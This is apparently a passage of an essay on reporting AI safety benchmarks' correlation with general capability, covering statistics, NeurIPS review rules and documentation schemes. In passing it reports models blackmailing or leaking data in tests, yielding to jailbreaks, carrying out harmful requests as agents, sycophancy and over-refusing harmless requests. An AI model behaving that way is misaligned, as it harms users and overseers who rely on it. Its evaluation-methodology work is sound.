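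The older models that Wang and colleagues tested scored from 17% to 99% on InjecAgent. The two studies set up the test differently, but a rough comparison suggests that InjecAgent could distinguish between models from 2024 and 2025 but hardly distinguishes between those from 2026. A capability correlation calculated on the older models would be informative about them, while one calculated on the newer models would depend almost entirely on the two that failed any test. Li and colleagues recommend that new agent safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability benchmarks, but they do not specify which models to use.

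### How do the range of models and the choice of statistic matter?

Researchers often check a new benchmark by correlating it with established ones. They hope for a high correlation if the new benchmark is meant to be a cheaper substitute, and a low one if it is meant to measure something new. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues examined how the details of these comparisons affect the result in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (2024), using more than 40 benchmarks and over 200 models. Most of the benchmarks measured capability, but safety benchmarks have the same statistical problems.

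When Perlitz and colleagues used small, random sets of models, the standard deviation of the correlations between benchmarks approached 0.25. The correlation between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench could range from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on how many models they included.

They also found that benchmarks agree less about models of similar quality than about models from the whole range. Most benchmarks can distinguish a very weak model from a very strong one, but small errors can reverse the order of two similar models. The 2024 study covered chat models from 0.5 billion parameters upwards, so its correlations describe a wide range. Testing only the leading models would probably produce lower correlations for the same benchmarks, even if the benchmarks measured only capability.

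Testing a wide range of models is useful for judging whether years of rising safety scores reflect growing capability. It is less useful to a company choosing between two leading models. Perlitz and colleagues therefore recommend reporting agreement both across the whole range and within small groups of neighbouring models.

The correlation also depended on the choice of reference benchmark. Alpaca v2, an instruction-following test, correlated at 0.57 with MT-Bench and 0.82 with Chatbot Arena, though researchers think those two measure similar abilities. Perlitz and colleagues advise combining several reference benchmarks, as Ren and colleagues did with their capability score.

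Perlitz and colleagues mostly used Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It is usually smaller than Spearman's correlation. In the invented example of six models, Spearman's correlation for benchmark P was 0.89. The benchmark orders 13 of the 15 pairs by capability and reverses two, so Kendall's tau is 0.73. Perlitz and colleagues found that ordinary correlations between scores were about 0.2 higher than Kendall's tau. A threshold such as 40% therefore makes sense only for the statistic it was chosen for.

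One proposal is to compare a benchmark's correlation with those of other benchmarks, instead of using a fixed threshold, and to treat the benchmark as distinct if its correlation is more than one standard deviation below their average. The average correlation between capability benchmarks in the 2024 study was 67.5%, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points, which would put the threshold at about 53%. This is only an illustration, because the proposal calls for correlations with a combined reference, which tend to be higher. The advantage of a relative threshold is that it adjusts to the models tested. If a narrow range of models lowers every correlation, the threshold falls too.

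Perlitz and colleagues cut the standard deviation of their results from 0.31 to 0.10 by combining their advice on references, models and statistics. They recommend using at least ten models, and preferably more, drawn at random from the full range. Ten is far too few for a capability correlation near the 40% line, because the interval runs from −0.33 to 0.83.

### Does the figure describe the benchmark or past AI development?

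Commenting on the post by adamk and colleagues, shash42 objected that a capability correlation reveals more about how AI has progressed so far than about the benchmark. If developers had focused their safety work on different problems, the same questions would have produced different correlations. The commenter added that benchmark makers could lower the figure by testing more models with safety training.

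Adding a few models can change the figure substantially. Suppose ten models rank in the same order on capability and on a jailbreak test, so the rank correlation is 1. The benchmark's makers then add three small models that are less capable than the other ten but take the top three places for safety because they have had so much refusal training. If these three also rank in the same order on both measures, the correlation across all 13 models is −0.07. The makers need not intend to deceive anyone, since they may have added the small models because they are cheap to test.

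Khoja accepted that the figure depends on which models and capability benchmarks are used, but defended it as a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will persist as models grow. To address this dependence, he preferred to calculate the figure among similarly trained models, an idea that an earlier draft of the 2024 paper had emphasised more. He said that correlations differed between base and chat models, but that the differences were smaller and less consistent than the group had expected.

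Wang and colleagues' larger panel shows how hard this advice is to follow. They calculated correlations with capability separately for each developer with at least four models.

| Developer | Models | Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks | Capability and jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
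| OpenAI | 8 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | 0.80 |

These figures could reflect real differences between developers, but most of them are based on only four or five models. Even if capability and safety were unrelated, four models would rank in exactly opposite orders on the two once in 24 times. Models from the same developer may also have been trained differently, because they can span several generations. Comparing models with the same safety training is cleaner, but there are seldom enough of them to measure a correlation well. Grouping models from several developers by training technique would give larger samples, if the developers disclosed how they trained them.

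The objection is stronger for some benchmarks than for others. R-Judge's balanced accuracy stayed correlated with MMLU whichever developer's models were left out, so the correlation seems to come largely from what the test requires. Jailbreak resistance and avoiding blackmail depend much more on who made the model. Across 33 models from seven developers, Wang and colleagues found that, after adjusting for capability, differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the variation in avoiding blackmail or leaks and more than half of the variation in jailbreak resistance. o3-mini, Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 have similar capability scores but scored 0.99, 0.70 and 0.19 on the blackmail test. The correlation between such a benchmark and capability will depend heavily on which developers' models are tested.

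Even if the figure only describes past models, it is useful for checking a company's claims. A reader who sees a higher safety score wants to know whether it would have risen anyway as models became more capable, and the record of recent models helps answer that question. Using the figure to choose research problems is riskier, because the researcher has to assume that the pattern will hold for models that do not exist yet.

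In his reply, Khoja also pointed to the 2024 paper's advice to keep reassessing correlations. Benchmark makers usually publish their paper once, so others will often have to do the reassessing. They can add newer models, leave out one developer at a time or look only at the most capable models if the published table of scores also gives each model's exact version, developer and release date.

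## Should reporting it be a norm for new benchmarks?

A reporting norm would require benchmark makers to publish a correlation that is uncertain, depends on which models were tested and has several possible explanations. Ren and colleagues think the correlation is still worth having, because without it people would have to guess which benchmarks measure something separate from general capability.

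Researchers writing in 2026 support this general idea more widely than the capability correlation itself. Li and colleagues recommend reporting the correlation for agent safety benchmarks. Desai and colleagues instead want developers to check a new benchmark against many others, both those that measure the same concept and those that measure different ones. Wang and colleagues ask evaluators to publish a safety score along with what it measures, how they calculated it and which models they tested. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and makes ten recommendations, none of which is to report a capability correlation.

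### Does measurement catch what judgement misses?

Ren and colleagues argue for a norm mainly because a benchmark's rationale is a poor guide to its capability correlation. A newer example is DecodingTrust-Fair, a fairness benchmark in which the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from attributes such as age, education, race and gender. The model scores worse if its predictions differ more between races or genders.

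Desai and colleagues found that this bias benchmark was more closely related to knowledge benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks, though few readers would take it for a test of knowledge. Ignoring signs, its average correlation with the knowledge benchmarks was 0.14 higher (95% interval 0.05 to 0.24). The relationship was negative, so models with higher knowledge scores tended to look less fair. They suggest that a model that has learned about real income inequality may predict larger gaps between groups.

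Desai and colleagues singled out the benchmark because its correlations looked odd, and the questions then helped to explain them. That order of events responds to the possible criticism that anyone who read the questions closely would have expected the result. But it also makes the result less certain, because they tested the relationship on the scores that had suggested it.

Ren and colleagues also argue that popular benchmarks influence where research effort and funding go. A funder who pays for higher scores on a capability-linked benchmark may be buying an improvement that larger models would have brought anyway. This is plausible, but they offer no data on how funders decide, so the size of the benefit is unknown. If funders do follow published correlations, a misleading one will also misdirect their money, for example towards a benchmark whose low correlation mostly reflects noise.

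A norm that covered capability benchmarks would also make redundant tests easier to spot. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models by their scores on six benchmarks. They calculated its effective dimensionality, a rough upper limit on how many separate abilities the scores distinguish:

effective dimensionality = 1 ÷ (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₆²)

Here p₁ to p₆ are the shares of the variance that the six principal components capture. The effective dimensionality would be 6 if the shares were equal and 1 if one component captured everything. Across 4,576 models, it was 1.7, and the first component captured 75.6% of the variance. Two of the six benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), had a correlation of 0.96, so the leaderboard's average counted nearly the same ability twice. Such weighting matters because it can change the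 ranking. When Sha and Zhao weighted the six benchmarks at random, the top model changed 38% of the time.

Redundancy isn't always a fault. Sha and Zhao consider low dimensionality a strength in a focused test such as MATH, which is supposed to measure one thing. A new benchmark that ranks models the same way as an old one may also be useful if its questions are harder or have not leaked into training data.

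A low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark useful. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of commonsense tests, considers whether the tests have incremental validity, meaning that they add information about relevant outside outcomes beyond what indicators of general capability provide. A benchmark with a low capability correlation could add such information, but its makers would still have to show that it does.

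### Can benchmark makers afford it?

Makers of a new benchmark normally test it on several models anyway, so the extra work is testing more models and obtaining their capability scores. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on H200 chips, a type of high-end AI processor, for 56 benchmarks and 53 models, or about 19 hours per benchmark. They limited the computing time by using at most 1,000 questions from each benchmark and leaving out tasks with more than one turn. An agent benchmark, in which each task can take many steps, would need much more computing time.

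The makers of a new benchmark may not need to produce the capability scores themselves. Desai and colleagues have released their results, and they suggest running the new benchmark on some of the same models and reusing the existing scores for everything else. The makers would need to check that the old and new scores come from comparable conditions. When Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with HELM's, the average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four others, probably because the two projects formatted their prompts differently. These figures are rough because the comparison covered just three models.

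Yu and colleagues worry that demanding standards could widen existing inequalities between research teams. They are discussing their own recommendations, some of which require a lot of work, but the concern also applies to reporting correlations with general capability. Wang and colleagues, five independent researchers, are a partial counterexample. They obtained capability scores for 41 models by paying for access or using hosted services, without training any models themselves. They had more difficulty with agent benchmarks such as AgentDojo, which requires models that can use tools.

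Security can be a harder obstacle than money. A team that builds a benchmark about weapons may not want to send its questions to the companies that run closed models. It could test open models on its own computers and publish the scores without the questions, but the sample would then leave out many of the most capable models. Such a team needs a way to explain why it reports no correlation, because one based on a few unrepresentative models could be worse than none.

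### The precedent in psychological testing

Psychologists have long expected the makers of a new test to show how it relates to established ones. Campbell and Fiske's requirement of discriminant evidence built on work by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who argued in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs. Freiesleben turns their account into a procedure for AI benchmarks. Researchers write down how the construct should relate to others, design the tests, calculate the correlations and compare them with what they expected.

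On one theory of human abilities, for example, reasoning scores should rise with working memory and have little relation to emotional intelligence. If the results differ, the test, the theory, or both may be flawed. Freiesleben would usually suspect the test first, because researchers have only begun to develop rigorous ways of validating AI benchmarks.

This precedent supports a stricter norm than the one Ren and colleagues propose. Benchmark makers would also have to say in advance what correlation they expect.

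The psychologist Denny Borsboom rejects this approach to validity. He holds that a test is valid only if the property it is meant to measure exists and differences in that property cause the differences in scores, so "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben replies that a real cause would produce systematic correlations, so the expected pattern is at least a necessary condition for validity. That is enough to justify reporting a correlation, because an unexpected correlation can give a reason to doubt a benchmark, even though no correlation can establish that the benchmark measures what its makers claim.

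AI researchers also have less excuse than psychologists for skipping the comparison, because they can easily give a model dozens of tests, while psychologists struggle to get the same people to take many.

### Could the figure do more harm than good?

If reviewers start to prefer low correlations, benchmark makers will look for ways to get them. A noisy test or an odd scoring rule can lower the correlation without improving the benchmark. Yu and colleagues argue more generally that fixed metrics encourage gaming, and cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

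Even honest makers could get a misleadingly low correlation by trying several scoring rules. Suppose a team tries five rules on 26 models, and the scores under each rule have a true correlation of 0.5 with capability. If the chance errors were independent, the lowest of the five measured correlations would average about 0.29, well below the 40% line. In practice the effect is smaller, because all five results come from the same models and their errors are correlated. The team could address this by choosing the scoring rule in advance or publishing the correlation for every rule it tried. It should also report the benchmark's reliability, so readers can see whether noise might explain a low correlation.

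People may also be tempted to use a single number as a pass mark, and at least one paper already does something close to this. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) takes nine measures from the 2024 study and calls them "safetywashing-proof". They include the sycophancy test, despite its strong negative correlation with capability, and CrowS-Pairs, whose low correlation could easily be due to chance. Apart from the three jailbreak tests, many of the correlations between the nine measures are very low, so the shared label does not identify a shared safety property.

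High correlations could lead people to make the opposite mistake and dismiss tests they still need. Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. They estimated that 4.2% of these teenagers' ChatGPT conversations about self-injury, or about 100,000 a month, get responses that lack empathy or misjudge the teenager's concerns. The estimate rests on rough assumptions about how many teenagers use chatbots and how often. But a company or regulator would want to know the failure rate even if more capable models reliably did better, and they can't get it from the capability correlation, which uses only ranks.

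Researchers could still measure such properties under the proposal, and Ren and colleagues accept that benchmarks have diagnostic uses. The danger is in how others interpret the correlation. Desai and colleagues, who aim to improve safety evaluation, acknowledge that people could use evidence of weak safety benchmarks to argue against it. Benchmark makers could reduce this risk by stating next to the correlation whether the test is meant to track progress in safety research or to inform decisions about releasing a model.

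A more basic criticism is that a capability correlation does not address the most serious problems with safety benchmarks. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) examines tests that describe a situation and ask a model to judge it or say what it would do. It argues that there is a "fundamental disconnect" between what these tests measure and the safety of AI systems. In such a test, a model reads a short description and usually picks from a few answers, but as an agent, it has to find the relevant facts in emails and files, use tools and carry out a plan over many steps. The paper cites experiments in which models that usually refused harmful requests in conversation often carried them out as agents, without any jailbreak, though it describes its evidence as preliminary.

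Their examples include both ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI. The capability correlation is high for ETHICS and negative for MACHIAVELLI, so a reader who relied on it would think much better of MACHIAVELLI. But the objection applies to both benchmarks if someone uses the scores to predict how an AI agent will behave.

Yu and colleagues criticise the field on similar grounds. Of the benchmarks they reviewed, 68% tested only isolated, single-turn exchanges, and only 38% based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. They warn of a situation in which "legible metrics satisfy multiple stakeholders while neglecting what matters most to affected communities". A capability correlation is a very legible metric, and a benchmark could have a low correlation without testing anything that matters.

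Supporters of the norm can answer that a check for one error doesn't have to detect every other error. This is a good answer as long as reviewers keep checking for the others. The main reason to worry about giving the correlation a prominent place in a benchmark paper is that reviewers might check for fewer of them once they see a respectable figure, though whether they would is unknown.

The last objection is that the correlation goes out of date. Ren and colleagues think ANLI may have measured something distinct from general capability in earlier models. If ANLI's makers had published a low correlation then, it would still be in their paper. Sha and Zhao face the same problem with effective dimensionality and advise researchers to recalculate it as new models appear. Others can recalculate the correlation too if the benchmark's makers date it and publish the scores used to compute it.

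### Why would this norm hold when others have failed?

Ren and colleagues' paper contains an argument against relying on norms. One of their examples is corruption robustness, a model's ability to recognise images despite damage such as blur or noise. Early researchers proposed metrics that controlled for capability. One way is to count only how much accuracy falls when the images are damaged, so that a model gets no credit for its accuracy on undamaged images. Later researchers drifted towards evaluations that correlated more with capability.

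Ren and colleagues' other example is Google DeepMind's use of BBQ's disambiguated questions as a safety metric, which ignored the questions' stated purpose. They conclude that hardly anyone enforces the norms that benchmark makers set. They prefer benchmarks designed to control for capability, as RMS calibration error does by leaving accuracy out.

A norm about reporting the correlation is easier to enforce than norms about how to use a benchmark, though people who ignore those might ignore it too. It applies only to the benchmark's makers, once, when they publish, and a reviewer can easily see whether the figure is there. Norms about use apply to everyone who quotes the benchmark, including companies that would benefit from breaking them, and nobody has the job of checking. Once the figure is public, a journalist or rival can look it up even if a company leaves it out of an announcement.

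A published correlation for the disambiguated questions would have made Google DeepMind's mistake easier to point out, but it might not have prevented the mistake, since the makers' plain description didn't. This reply also depends on reviewers to insist on the figure, and companies often release benchmarks without peer review, so nobody can insist on it.

Good design does not remove the need for reporting, because benchmark makers have to measure the correlation to find out whether their design worked. The attacks in AdvGLUE, for example, did not lower its correlation with capability. Good design can also be lost through the drift that Ren and colleagues describe. The early corruption metrics had a built-in control for capability, but later researchers used other metrics.

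Some norms last. For example, researchers who study how models detect unfamiliar inputs commonly compare methods on the same model, so that they don't credit a method for gains that come from a more capable model. Such norms are harder to maintain when a metric becomes popular, but a norm of reporting correlation with general capability would be less affected, since publishing the correlation does not stop anyone from competing for a high score. For the same reason, it would probably change what benchmark papers contain more than what companies claim.

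### Four versions of the rule

A norm could cover all new benchmarks, only safety benchmarks, or only benchmarks whose makers claim to measure something distinct from general capability. It could also let makers omit the correlation if they explain why. The table shows how far each version addresses the main objections.

| Objection | All benchmarks | Safety benchmarks | Claims of a distinct construct | Optional with reasons |
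|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers will aim for a low figure | No | No | Partly | No |
| A high figure will discredit useful tests | Partly | No | Mostly | Mostly |
| People will use it as a pass mark | No | No | Partly | No |
| Some teams cannot test enough models | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| The figure will go out of date | No | No | No | No |

Requiring all benchmarks to report the correlation would avoid arguments about which ones concern safety. It would also make high correlations common enough to carry less stigma. But for most capability benchmarks, the result would be predictable. Every pair of the twelve benchmarks that Zhu examined correlated positively. Developers of a new mathematics test would usually have to pay to confirm that it is related to other tests of ability, which they don't dispute.

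Requiring only safety benchmarks to report the correlation is closest to what Ren and colleagues wrote, and it concentrates the effort where a misleading score does the most harm. However, benchmark makers could avoid the requirement by dropping the word "safety". The rule would also cover diagnostic tests of dangerous skills. Scores on these tests are expected to correlate highly with capability, and readers might mistake that for a flaw.

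If the rule applied only to makers who claim to measure a distinct construct, the correlation would always be relevant to a claim they had made. This version is closest to the practice in psychology, especially if makers also state the correlation they expect. Stating an expected correlation makes a universal pass mark less attractive and reduces the reward for a correlation near zero.

Such a rule can also confirm a claim. Developers of over-refusal benchmarks, which test whether models turn down harmless requests, say these benchmarks measure something that ordinary refusal tests miss. Desai and colleagues compared one, OR-Bench, with three groups of capability benchmarks. Ignoring signs, its average correlation with other over-refusal benchmarks was 0.52 to 0.62 higher than with any of those groups. But over-refusal is more likely to be confused with refusal than with capability, and Desai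 and colleagues found that models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. A rule for benchmarks that claim to measure a distinct construct should therefore require a comparison with the most similar construct as well as with capability.

Benchmark makers can avoid this version of the norm by wording their claims carefully. They might write only that their questions "relate to" honesty, while users treat the benchmark as a measure of honesty. Reviewers could prevent this by counting a benchmark's name and advertised purpose as claims.

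An optional norm places the least burden on small teams and on benchmarks with restricted questions. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025), a checklist for programming benchmarks, similarly suggests comparing results with those on related benchmarks and looking for correlations, for example with model size, but doesn't specify a figure to report. But under an optional norm, benchmark makers who find a low correlation would have more reason to publish it than those who find a high one, so the published figures would make benchmarks look more distinct from capability than they are. Explanations can also become routine. Yu and colleagues found that 94% of the safety benchmarks they reviewed acknowledged uncertainty, but typically in a disclaimer.

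The most defensible rule combines two of these versions. Makers who claim to measure a distinct construct would have to report the correlation unless they had a specific reason not to, such as too few suitable models or questions that are too dangerous to share. They would still publish the scores of the models they tested, unless the scores themselves were sensitive, so that others could calculate the correlation when more results became available. Makers could still aim for a low correlation, but the requirement would apply mainly where readers need it, and a small team would not be pushed into publishing a correlation based on six models.

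## Do conferences, checklists and benchmark papers ask for it now?

NeurIPS does not ask for a capability correlation in its 2026 call for benchmark papers or its reviewer instructions, although Ren and colleagues published their proposal in the conference's proceedings. Four recent documentation schemes don't require one either. Researchers who study existing benchmarks have taken up the idea, but there is much less evidence that the makers of new benchmarks have.

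### What does NeurIPS require?

In 2026 NeurIPS renamed its Datasets & Benchmarks Track the Evaluations & Datasets Track. In a blog post about the change, NeurIPS (2026) says that scientific conclusions often depend as much on what researchers measure, and how they interpret it, as on model design. It says authors who submit a dataset should therefore explain what claims the dataset can support, along with the assumptions and limits of those claims. The post gives improved safety as an example of such a claim.

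The request in the blog post comes close to the reason for reporting a capability correlation. If the makers of an honesty benchmark claim that a higher score means a more honest model, they are assuming that the score doesn't simply reflect how much the model knows. But they can satisfy the request by stating that assumption, and they have to test it only if a reviewer insists.

The strictest rules cover access and documentation. The NeurIPS (2026) call for papers requires authors to host new datasets where every reviewer can open them, and to describe them in Croissant, a standard machine-readable format. The description must include fields on responsible AI, such as the data's limitations, known biases and intended uses. The organisers rejected submissions without a full review if they clearly lacked a valid Croissant file. Authors must also release their code if their main contribution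 is something reusable, such as a benchmark suite.

Reviewers have more discretion over scientific quality. In its reviewing guidelines, NeurIPS (2026) gives them four criteria for a new benchmark:

| Criterion | What reviewers consider |
|---|---|
| Quality | Whether the makers designed the tasks, chose the items and set up the evaluation rigorously, and whether they deal with saturation and overfitting |
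| Clarity | Whether another team could run the benchmark from the paper |
| Significance | Whether the benchmark fills a meaningful gap, allows reliable comparisons or changes how people measure progress |
| Originality | Whether the tasks, set-up or analysis offer something new |

Reviewers must also consider authors' claims, whatever the type of paper. Neither the call nor the guidelines mention discriminant validity or correlation with general capability.

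A reviewer could still ask for the correlation under these criteria, because quality includes whether the evidence supports the claims, and a benchmark that ranks models just as existing ones do may not fill a meaningful gap. But another reviewer might be satisfied if a few experts had read the questions and agreed that they test honesty, so whether the makers have to report a correlation depends on who reviews the paper.

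The guidelines list mandatory checks for new benchmarks, but these cover anonymity, code and dataset documentation. Some of these checks are flexible. The call requires code for a benchmark suite, but the checks for benchmark papers only strongly encourage it, and reviewers assess the authors' reasons for leaving it out. If NeurIPS added a capability correlation to the list, it could treat missing correlations the same way, which would resemble the rule with exceptions described in the previous section.

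Authors also fill in a general NeurIPS checklist, which reviewers can consult. NeurIPS tells reviewers that a "no" answer to some questions is typically not a reason to reject a paper, so adding a question about capability correlation would encourage authors to report the figure without forcing them to.

Anyone will soon be able to check whether reviewers ask for benchmarks to be compared with measures of general capability. NeurIPS sent out its decisions on September 24, 2026, and it makes the reviews of accepted papers public, along with the reviewers' discussions with authors. A search of these would miss some of the most relevant cases, because authors can keep the reviews of rejected papers private, and redundant benchmarks are more likely to be rejected.

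### Where would the figure go in a documentation scheme?

Since late 2025, researchers have proposed several documentation schemes, which are templates for recording how a benchmark works or how someone tested a model. If a scheme had a field for the benchmark's correlation with general capability, benchmark makers would at least have to decide whether to leave it empty.

*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues at Meta, 2025) introduces a 27-question questionnaire for people who create evaluations. *Auto-Benchmark Card* (Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues at IBM, 2025) introduces software that fills in BenchmarkCards, a template that other researchers proposed in 2024. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines information about benchmarks, models and test results in one public database. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) proposes VERSIO-AI, a checklist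 for papers that test existing models on applied tasks.

| Scheme | Proposed by | What it documents | Closest place for the figure | Is the figure mandatory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eval Factsheets | Bordes and colleagues | An evaluation and how it works | The question on validation | No, other kinds of evidence are enough |
| Auto-BenchmarkCard | Hofmann and colleagues | A benchmark | The sections on methodology and limitations | No, the software uses whatever its sources contain |
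| Evaluation Cards | Reuel and colleagues | Benchmarks, models and reported results | "Validity", under the design of the evaluation | No, a card can be incomplete |
| VERSIO-AI | Gringras and Salahshoor | A paper's tests of existing models | None of its 13 items | No |

The Eval Factsheets questionnaire has the most suitable field. In its section on reliability and validity, makers describe how they checked that the evaluation measures what it is supposed to measure. The online version, Meta's *Eval Factsheet*, suggests expert review, pilot studies or "correlation with known measures". A correlation with general capability would fit in this field.

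But Bordes and colleagues want to know whether a new evaluation correlates with accepted benchmarks of similar constructs, so a high correlation counts in its favour. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, this is convergent evidence, while a correlation with general capability provides discriminant evidence. The makers of a new honesty benchmark could report a high correlation with TruthfulQA as validation. But TruthfulQA itself had an 81.2% correlation with general capability in the 2024 study, so both benchmarks might simply be measuring knowledge.

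Two other questions on the form come closer to discriminant validity. In one, makers list related benchmarks and explain how theirs differs from them or improves on them. Makers would claim here to measure something distinct, but they can answer by describing their tasks. In the other, makers report the robustness tests they carried out. Bordes and colleagues include among these tests controls for confounds, meaning other properties that could affect the scores. General capability is such a confound, but the controls they list are changes to the evaluation itself, such as using pairs of inputs that differ in only one respect.

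The questionnaire has mandatory and optional elements, and Bordes and colleagues prioritize making reproducibility mandatory. Whether the validation question is mandatory makes little difference to the reporting of capability correlations, because benchmark makers can answer it without calculating one.

Bordes and colleagues filled in three factsheets as examples, and none of them includes a capability correlation. The validation entry for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, explains that experienced programmers wrote the problems and that test cases check each one. The entry for ImageNet gives human accuracy and describes how the images are organised. Both entries help readers judge the quality of the tasks, but not whether the benchmark measures something that other benchmarks don't.

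The third example, MT-Bench, also appeared in the 2024 study, where it had a capability correlation of 78.7% among chat models. Its December 2025 factsheet instead reports evidence about the judge, the language model that marks the answers. GPT-4's judgments agreed with human preferences 80% of the time, and another model agreed with GPT-4 75% of the time. This is useful evidence that the scores reflect human preferences, but not that they measure anything distinct from capability.

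The MT-Bench factsheet warns that the benchmark is unsuitable for assessing safety because it doesn't test for harmful outputs. If a company presented a higher MT-Bench score as a safety improvement, a reader could cite this warning, which would work about as well as citing the benchmark's correlation with general capability. But benchmark makers can only write such a warning if they foresee the misuse, which is harder when their benchmark includes questions about a safety property and they believe it measures that property.

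### Can software fill the gap?

Makers might be more willing to document their benchmarks if software did it for them. Hofmann and colleagues note that people often leave the evaluation, limitations and risks fields blank in model cards, which document AI models. They cite a study that found only 14% of model cards mention risks, and 96% of those use identical text.

To create a card, their software first collects information about the benchmark from a catalogue of evaluations, the benchmark's Hugging Face page and the original paper. A language model then writes the sections of the card, such as purpose, methodology and limitations, and another tool adds possible risks. Finally, the software splits the card into short statements, looks for relevant passages in the sources, and scores each statement from 0 (the sources contradict it) to 1 (they support it). Someone can correct low-scoring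 statements by hand or have a language model rewrite them.

If a benchmark paper reported a capability correlation, this process might copy it into the card, but it would not calculate a missing one. The final check would not reveal the omission either, since the software checks only the statements that are on the card. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of a benchmark that is mainly in English and Spanish, with a few questions about Portuguese. A card that listed only Portuguese would pass the check.

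The software also can't detect when a paper mislabels what its benchmark measures, because it checks whether the card matches the paper. If a paper describes a test of knowledge as a test of honesty, a card that repeats this description will get a high score. A correlation with general capability could raise suspicion of mislabelling, but someone has to run models on the benchmark first.

### Do people fill in the fields that already exist?

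Evaluation Cards offers the best evidence on this point. Reuel and colleagues applied their scheme to 635 existing benchmarks and found that the median benchmark had information for only 10.7% of the fields they checked. Some of the missing information may exist in places their software didn't read, but the figure is so low that one more optional field would probably stay empty for most benchmarks.

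Reuel and colleagues chose not to make fields compulsory. They argue that long forms create work for evaluators and that few people have adopted them in the past. They take most of their information from existing databases and accept incomplete cards. The EvalEval Coalition, the group behind the project, displays undisclosed fields next to disclosed ones on its website. If the capability correlation had its own field, visitors could see at once when a benchmark's makers had not published it.

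The way Reuel and colleagues chose their fields makes this unlikely for now. They reviewed 52 papers on how to evaluate AI systems and extracted 730 recommendations, which they organised into five groups, from designing an evaluation to publishing its results. They also drew on earlier frameworks, including BetterBench, a 2024 scheme for assessing benchmark quality. "Validity" appears as a topic under design. But when they turned the recommendations into fields, they kept only items likely to appear in published material, because fields that nobody could fill would discourage people from using the cards.

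This is a sensible rule for a database, but it makes the capability correlation hard to introduce. Benchmark makers have little reason to publish the figure while no reviewer requests it and no form includes it, and people building a database from published information have little reason to add a field for it while few papers report it. A conference could change this more easily than a database could, because it can ask authors for something new before it accepts their papers.

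The database could also make it less important for benchmark makers to cooperate. It contains about 102,000 results for 5,816 models, so in principle someone could calculate capability correlations for many benchmarks at once and update them as new models appear, whereas a figure in a paper goes out of date.

The data are not yet good enough for that. With 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, the results cover less than 3% of the roughly 3.7 million possible pairs. (The table that Ho and colleagues used for their capability index was about a fifth full.) Testing conditions are often unknown too. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. Where more than one organisation had reported the same measurement, the results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Differences that large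 could easily reverse the order of two similar models and so change the correlation.

A smaller calculation might still work, using a few dozen models that one organisation had tested under the same conditions on both a safety benchmark and several capability benchmarks. Popular safety benchmarks would get correlations first, and new ones would have to wait until enough people had used them. By then, companies might already have quoted scores on the new ones.

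### A checklist inspired by safetywashing

None of the 13 items in the VERSIO-AI checklist concerns correlation with capability, even though Gringras and Salahshoor name the 2024 safetywashing study as the work most similar in method to their own and call the checklist its "reporting-standards sibling".

They are trying to prevent a different mistake. Suppose doctors test a small, cheap chatbot on medical diagnosis, with its reasoning mode turned off, and conclude that "AI" cannot diagnose patients. Readers may then apply that conclusion to much more capable systems. As in safetywashing, the claim goes beyond what the test showed, but a capability correlation would not help here.

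Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that tested language models. In the median paper, the most capable model tested was 10.45 points behind the best available model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For comparison, 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the later and larger Claude Opus 4.5. The 10.45-point estimate depends on assumed test dates, because most papers do not state when they ran their tests. Where the date was missing, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the tests took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raised the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a year reduced it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points.

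So the typical paper probably tests models that are behind the frontier, but how far behind is uncertain. The audit mainly covers applied research in fields such as medicine, law and education, so it doesn't show that the makers of new benchmarks test equally outdated models.

The checklist would still help someone calculate a capability correlation, because it covers details needed to match a safety score with the right capability score. These include the exact model version, the test date, the reasoning mode, the amount of reasoning allowed, tool use and the number of runs. Many papers leave these out. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could examine gave the test date. Among those that tested models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. A model can score very differently with reasoning on and off, so without this detail a reader could pair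 a safety score from one setting with a capability score from the other.

Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject without review any paper that omits certain items, but they have published two versions of this rule. Their paper would require the model version, the reasoning mode and the kind of claim being made, such as whether it concerns the most capable models or only one class of model. Their separate specification would require the model version and the date. They acknowledge that they have not reconciled the two. The checklist is still a proposal, and they have invited comments on it.

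They estimate that the three items in the paper would take about two sentences to report. This suggests a practical reason why checklists leave out the capability correlation. Authors already know which model they tested and when, but a capability correlation can require more experiments, so it fits poorly in a checklist meant to be quick to complete.

### What do surveys of benchmark papers find?

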